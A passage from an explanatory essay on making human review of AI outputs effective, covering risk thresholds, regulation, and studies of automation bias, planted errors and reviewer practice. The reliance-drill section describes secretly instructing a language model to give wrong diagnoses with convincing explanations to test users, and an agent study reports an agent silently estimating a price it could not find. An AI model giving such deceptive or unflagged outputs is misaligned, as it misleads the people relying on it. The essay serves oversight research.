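The threshold can also depend on whether people state it directly or it is calculated from estimates of the harms. According to de Rooij and colleagues, most physicians say they would treat suspected tuberculosis of the lungs only if its probability was at least 20% to 50%, but calculated thresholds are typically 2% to 3%. In a study of 28 health professionals in Rwanda, the average stated threshold was 52.5%, while the threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8%, or 11.9% after allowing for cost and regret.

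One explanation is that clinicians consider a death from unnecessary treatment worse than a death from untreated disease. Another is that people find it hard to combine several harms and probabilities in their heads. The first is a value judgement that a hospital might want to respect, while the second is a mistake that it should correct. A hospital can't tell the two apart if it asks staff only for a threshold, so it is better to ask about each harm separately and calculate the threshold from their answers.

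People may also feel that harm from an AI is worse than the same harm from a doctor. If the hospital counted the AI's errors as twice as severe, the failure rate at which a person should take over urgent cases would fall from 0.74% to 0.37%. Patients may not share that preference, so the hospital should state it openly instead of just including it in a larger L.

### What current rules require

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Manufacturers must set criteria for acceptable risk, including criteria for cases where nobody can estimate the probability. The standard doesn't specify acceptable levels of risk, so the manufacturer makes the first judgement, and regulators may challenge it. Manufacturers must also verify that their safety measures work and consider any new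 risks the measures create. A manufacturer that counts a doctor's review as a safety measure therefore has reason to measure both the errors that reviewers catch and the correct outputs they reject.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems, in proportion to their risk, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

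In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, but they don't say what share of errors an overseer must catch. They warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration said in new guidance that it would generally not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software otherwise qualifies for the exemption.

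The exemption depends on whether a clinician could review the recommendation, not on how many errors clinicians catch. In the worked example, if reviewers caught only 5% of the AI's errors, checking would never be the best choice for urgent cases. The hospital should then rely on the AI if its failure rate was below 0.4% and give the cases to a person if it was higher.

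## What keeps human checks working when failures are rare?

If reviewers catch only 5% of an AI's errors, a hospital gains almost nothing from their review. The hospital can try to improve the check by loosening reviewers' criterion, so that they reject more outputs, both correct and incorrect, or by raising their sensitivity, so that they better distinguish errors from correct outputs.

When failures are rare, lowering the threshold for rejecting outputs adds many more false rejections than improving a reviewer's ability to tell errors from correct outputs, which d′ measures. Suppose an AI makes 10 errors in 10,000 outputs, and a reviewer with a d′ of 2 catches half of them while rejecting 2% of correct outputs. If the reviewer lowered the threshold enough to catch 84% of the errors, they would catch about three more but wrongly reject nearly 1,400 more correct outputs, or about 400 for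 each additional error caught. Raising d′ to 3 could catch the same number of errors with no additional false rejections.

### What to tell reviewers

Telling people how accurate the AI is may be the easiest remedy, but it made no significant difference to how well they did in one experiment. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, asked 94 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man, with advice from a face-recognition model that was right about 93% of the time. They described the model as 95% accurate for some pairs and 70% accurate for others, and gave no figure for the rest. When the model was wrong, participants did worse on average than people did without its help. Only 14 of the 192 pairs came with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of stating the accuracy.

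In another experiment, Kokje and colleagues showed people the model's similarity score alongside its verdict. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point, but only because people followed correct advice more often. The scores for wrong verdicts were mostly close to the model's cutoff, but people didn't use this as a warning. Having a person judge these borderline cases without seeing the model's verdict might work better.

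Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*. In their study, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, saw a simulated AI's answers with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI was confident when right and unconfident when wrong, but by only 2 points where the reverse was true. The two groups contained different puzzles, which could explain part of the gap.

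The helpful kind of confidence, which the paper calls "calibrated", separates right answers from wrong ones. Statistical calibration alone does not guarantee this. The simulated AI was also wrong on half of the puzzles. A very reliable AI may make most of its errors with high confidence, and confident errors were the most damaging kind in the experiment.

Warnings are another option. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify invented tissue samples with help from an AI that was always wrong about one type, which made up a sixth of the samples. The participants then classified more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified the type that the AI got wrong.

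| What participants read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |

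The general warning clearly helped, and it did not make people reject noticeably more correct advice. The evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct" is weaker, because the two groups did not differ significantly. In a third experiment, people who had read the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without the AI.

Vicente and Matute also varied whether the AI's errors would leave a sick patient undiagnosed or give a healthy one a false diagnosis. This had no significant effect, so there is no good evidence that participants adjusted their reliance to the severity of the errors. The AI also failed often, on samples that people could classify correctly unaided. If an AI fails only once in 1,000 cases, an honest warning would put its error rate at 0.1%, which might reassure people instead of alerting them.

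### When to show the AI's answer

If people search before seeing the AI's answer, it can't sway that first search. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this with students she had trained to find cancers in mammograms. One image in ten contained a cancer. The software marked 60% of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20% and marked nothing for the other 20%. It also marked a quarter of the healthy images.

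| When the marks appeared | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: with the image | 26% | 30% |
| Experiment 1: on request, after an unaided search | 32% | 17% |
| Experiment 2: with the image | 29% | No significant difference |
| Experiment 2: always, after an unaided search | 21% | No significant difference |

Students who could choose asked for the marks on only 34% of images, and they didn't ask significantly more often when there was a cancer. Optional help therefore works poorly if people can't tell when they need it. Students missed the fewest cancers when they searched every image unaided and then saw the marks, and Kunar recommends this as the default.

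The improvement came from images where the software had marked the wrong place. Searching first made no significant difference for silent failures, where the software had marked nothing. Because the students reported only whether there was a cancer, not where it was, a student who saw a mark on healthy tissue and changed the answer to "cancer" would have scored a hit without finding the tumour. The students spent about half a second on their second look, compared with 1.3 seconds on the first, so they were probably not searching again.

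Searching first also has drawbacks. When the marks were correct, students who saw them from the start missed 6% of cancers, while those who had already given an answer missed 11%, perhaps because they were reluctant to change it. An eye-tracking study that Kunar cites found that readers search less of the image at first when they expect software to help them later.

The wording of the software's advice also matters. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) replaced the marks with a message beside the image. People missed fewer cancers when the message was definite ("Cancer Present" instead of "Cancer Likely") and appeared only as an alert. In other versions, every image carried a message, including "Cancer Absent" when the software found nothing. The researchers had expected this all-clear to make people stop searching early. If reviewers of AI output react the same way, a green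 tick on every item that passes an automatic test could do harm.

### Planting errors

Airport X-ray machines can insert images of fictional weapons into scans of real bags, so that screeners see weapons more often and supervisors can measure how many they miss. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes several experiments on this idea. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained a target, and added short blocks in which half did. When the volunteers got feedback in those blocks, they missed no more of the rare targets than of the common ones, but they raised more false alarms. When Wolfe and colleagues tried the method with newly trained airport screeners in 2013, sensitivity improved as well.

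The effect of a block wears off within a few dozen images. It also seems to depend on the planted targets resembling the real ones. Frequent water bottles did not help volunteers find rare guns, but frequent tools helped them find other tools. So planting wrong doses in an AI's reports may do little to help reviewers notice missing warnings.

Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double screening, in which two people view each image and a third settles disagreements. With planted targets, one person viewed each image and spent the time saved on extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with more realistic tumours, participants probably found more of them, but false alarms almost tripled to about 20%, and sensitivity was no better than with double screening. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

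A similar rise in false overrides would be even harder to justify for a reliable AI. An AI that errs once in 1,000 cases makes 10 errors in 10,000. If reviewers overrode 20% of its correct outputs instead of 7%, they would make about 1,300 more false overrides in those 10,000 cases. Even if the change led them to catch all 10 errors, they would make 130 additional false overrides for each error caught. At 100 each, those 130 would cost 13,000, more than the 10,000 loss prevented by catching the error.

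The best share of planted errors depends on how severe the real ones are. Suppose reviewers learn from practice cases, of which a share q contain errors, and try to be right as often as possible. They will then demand that the evidence be at least (1 − q)/q times as likely to come from an error as from a correct output. The earlier formula gives the amount of evidence they should demand at work, where the failure rate is p, a false override costs M and an uncorrected error costs L. Setting the two equal gives

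(1 − q)/q = ((1 − p)/p) × (M/L)

With p = 0.1%, M = 100 and L = 10,000, about 9% of practice cases should contain errors. The share rises to 50% if L is 100,000 and falls to 1% if L is 1,000. People adjust only roughly to what they see, so these figures are a starting point for a trial.

Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment that varied the practice cases on which people received feedback. The 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells on a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the images that needed labels. A third of the images that participants saw came with feedback, and cancerous cells appeared in either 20% or 50% of those. With the 50% mix, people missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms, as the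 theory predicts. Feedback after every trial tends to strengthen the low-prevalence effect, so organisations that give such feedback need to consider which cases they choose.

The researchers also asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no. When they combined yes-or-no answers from nine people who had received the 20% feedback, the majority missed 28% of cancerous cells. Averaging nine probabilities gave fewer misses, but the averages were still too low for many cancerous cells. The researchers corrected them using images with known answers. If x is the stated probability, the corrected value y satisfies

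ln(y/(1 − y)) = a · ln(x/(1 − x)) + b

where a and b are the values that best fit the known answers. Correcting each person's probabilities and then the group averages cut misses to about 9%, with false alarms at only about 3%. Correcting only the individual probabilities made misses much more common, at around 55%.

Reviewers of AI output could likewise estimate how likely each output is to be wrong. The organisation could then set the cutoff according to how severe an error would be, and might ask for a second look at any output rated above 1%. However, the experiment used nine people per image and a prevalence of 20%, and few organisations could afford nine reviewers for every output of an AI that errs once in 1,000 cases.

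### Reliance drills

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting errors to test people as well as to train them. In a reliance drill, an organisation secretly makes an AI's advice worse and sees whether the user notices. For example, a hidden instruction can make a language model give a wrong diagnosis with a convincing explanation. Companies already run similar tests by sending employees fake scam emails.

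Before a drill, investigators choose a mistake that matters but isn't obvious, and make sure they can stop it from causing real harm. Afterwards they correct any damage, explain the exercise to the user, and offer a warning or training if needed. In settings such as nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. They also warn that drills could make staff anxious, lead them to reject good advice, or drive them to unmonitored AI tools. They report no trials of the method, so its benefits are still hypothetical.

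A reviewer can miss a drill without relying too much on the AI. With the figures from the section on complacency, the best length of check for an AI that errs in 0.1% of cases catches 80% of its errors, so a reviewer who checked for exactly that long would fail one drill in five. An employer who demanded a perfect record would be asking for longer checks than the errors justify. Drills should also count false overrides, where the reviewer rejects a correct output.

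### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first one misses. If each catches half of the AI's errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%. If the correlation between their misses is 0.6, they catch only 60%.

The correlation between two reviewers' misses can determine whether the second review is worthwhile. Suppose an AI errs in 0.2% of cases and each uncorrected error costs 10,000. A second reviewer would save an average of 5 per case if the misses were independent, but only 2 if their correlation were 0.6. If the second review costs 2 per case in effort and up to 1 in false overrides, it is worthwhile when the misses are independent but at best breaks even when the correlation is 0.6.

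Evidence on whether pairing people reduces misses is mixed. Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that when one searcher missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. In a later experiment that Kunar describes, two readers missed fewer cancers than one. Readers in the same room became more sensitive, while those who worked apart used a less strict criterion for reporting a cancer than people usually do when targets are rare.

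The rule for combining reviewers' verdicts also affects how many rare errors they catch. In laboratory data that Epping and colleagues analysed, individuals missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of cells were cancerous, and majority votes missed even more. If three independent reviewers each catch 30% of errors, a majority vote catches only 22%, while acting on any single objection catches 66%. But if each reviewer wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs, acting on any single objection would wrongly reject about 3%.

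Giving reviewers different evidence is a more promising way to make their errors independent. One reviewer could look up the sources while another works out the answer without seeing the AI's. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* notes that a person and a second AI model may rely on the same incorrect reference material, and then neither is likely to notice the error.

### Reviewing the work of AI agents

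An AI agent that browses websites or runs programs can take dozens of steps, so a reviewer has to check more than the final answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of how to display those steps, each with 12 participants.

In the first study, participants used an agent that listed its actions with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find a child's price and had estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Many participants found the record of the agent's actions too long to review comfortably.

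The second study tested shorter displays. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a cited summary, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The displays were tested on different tasks, so the ranking is tentative. Participants often accepted wrong answers because the agent's method seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But an agent can follow a sensible method and still misread a price. With a list of assumptions, the reviewer can see where to look.

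For the final study, the researchers built a new display around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than before, by 0.85 standard deviations. With 12 participants, the study was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy.

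Faster checks are useful because they make it worthwhile to check for rarer failures. The added confidence is a problem if it discourages people from asking for a second opinion. An organisation can't use reviewers' confidence to decide which work needs another look, just as it couldn't with the programmers who missed silent failures.

### Testing people and AI together

To find out whether any of these remedies works, an organisation has to test the AI and its reviewers together. Joint Activity Testing, the method that Morey, Rayo and Woods used with nurses, tests people with and without the AI on cases where its output is strong, mediocre or poor. It reports results separately for each level of output quality, which shows how people perform when the AI fails, even if they do well on easy cases.

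Testing reviewers on known failures makes rare failures practical to study, because testers don't have to wait for them to turn up in a random sample. A test with 50 known failures can estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about 14 percentage points. The organisation then has to combine that share with a failure rate from another source.

Failures that testers know about may be easier to spot than those nobody has discovered, so a test built from known failures could overstate how well reviewers do. People also find a larger share of targets when targets are common, as the radiologists in the mammography study did, so a test in which a third of the outputs are poor will probably make reviewers look better than they are at work. Planting only a few failures in ordinary work would give a more realistic figure, but collecting 50 results would take much longer, and someone would have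 to withdraw each planted failure before it did harm.

### Keeping the skill to check

Reviewers can lose the ability to check if software does most of the checking. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* models an organisation whose staff look for errors with an automated checker that sometimes breaks down. Practice maintains their skills but takes time. A better checker makes human skill less useful while the checker is working, so the organisation provides less practice. The table gives the share of errors caught in a simulation with three checkers.

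| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation in the simulation bears the full harm from errors and minimises its expected loss. Over a long period, it misses 8.8% of errors with the best checker and 15.0% with the worst, so the best checker is worth having if all errors are equally harmful. But during breakdowns, which take up about a fifth of the time, it misses 41.3% with the best checker and 23.0% with the worst. If errors during breakdowns did more than about 2.7 times as much harm as other errors, and the organisation had not planned for this, the best checker would lead to more harm than the worst.

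One remedy is to require that staff can always catch a minimum share of errors without help. In the simulation, a 50% minimum adds about 15% to the organisation's costs with the best checker and nothing with the two weaker ones. Promising to retrain staff after a breakdown is not enough, because training takes time. If skill declines by 10% per period and training takes four periods to take effect, staff need to start with about 1.37 times (1/0.9³) the required skill.

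Some industries already require practice. US nuclear reactor operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts per quarter to stay active, and airline pilots need three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total experience was. This supports regular practice, but it doesn't show how much a reviewer of AI output would need. The simulation's figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured this chain of effects in a real organisation.

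An organisation can also work differently while the checker is down. With the best checker in the simulation, accepting false alarms on 20% of correct work instead of 5% raises the share of errors staff catch at the start of a breakdown from 21.5% to 50.6%. If the work can wait, stopping it until the checker is running again may be cheaper than keeping staff in constant practice.

### When to remove the human check

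If a check still catches very few errors after attempts to improve it, the organisation can let the AI work alone or give the work back to people. In the worked example for urgent cases, each check adds a loss of 2 from effort and about 1 from false overrides, and each uncorrected error adds a loss of 10,000. A person working alone has an expected loss of 40 per case. The table compares the options at two failure rates, with a nominal check that catches only 5% of errors.

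| AI's failure rate | AI alone | Nominal check | Check that catches half of errors | Person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 20 | 22 | 13 | 40 |
| 0.6% | 60 | 60 | 33 | 40 |

At a failure rate of 0.2%, the nominal check is slightly worse than no check, and full automation is the better choice if the hospital can't improve the check. At 0.6%, the nominal check does more damage if the hospital wrongly believes that it catches half of the errors, because the hospital would expect a loss of 33 and use the AI. The true loss would be 60, compared with 40 for a person working alone.

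The face-matching experiments are some evidence for full automation, since people with the AI's advice were on average no more accurate than the AI alone. But some individuals did better than the AI, and Kokje and colleagues note that even good face-recognition software sometimes matches a man's face with a woman's. Almost anyone would notice that error, so a very quick human check might still be worthwhile where such errors could do serious harm.

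Full automation is easiest to justify when tests put the upper bound on the failure rate below the level that would warrant using a person, and when someone can reverse or cap the losses. Some human review should continue even then. If auditors examine a random 1,000 of every 100,000 outputs and recognise the errors they see, they can expect to find about one error at a failure rate of 0.1% and ten at 1%. The audit would probably reveal a tenfold rise in the failure rate, but it would prevent few individual errors. It would also be too slow to stop a fault that affected every hospital on the same day.

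Not deploying the AI is better when its failure rate may be above the threshold and the available check can't make up the difference. It is also more cautious when a single failure could cause a loss that nobody can limit or repair, but only if the people or older systems that would do the work instead are less likely to cause it.

The law may rule out full automation. The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk systems, so a hospital would have to choose between an AI with a human check and a person working alone. At a failure rate of 0.2%, patients would be better off with the AI even if the check were nominal, with an expected loss of 22 instead of 40. But the Act requires oversight to be effective, and a reviewer who misses 95% of errors is unlikely to meet that standard.
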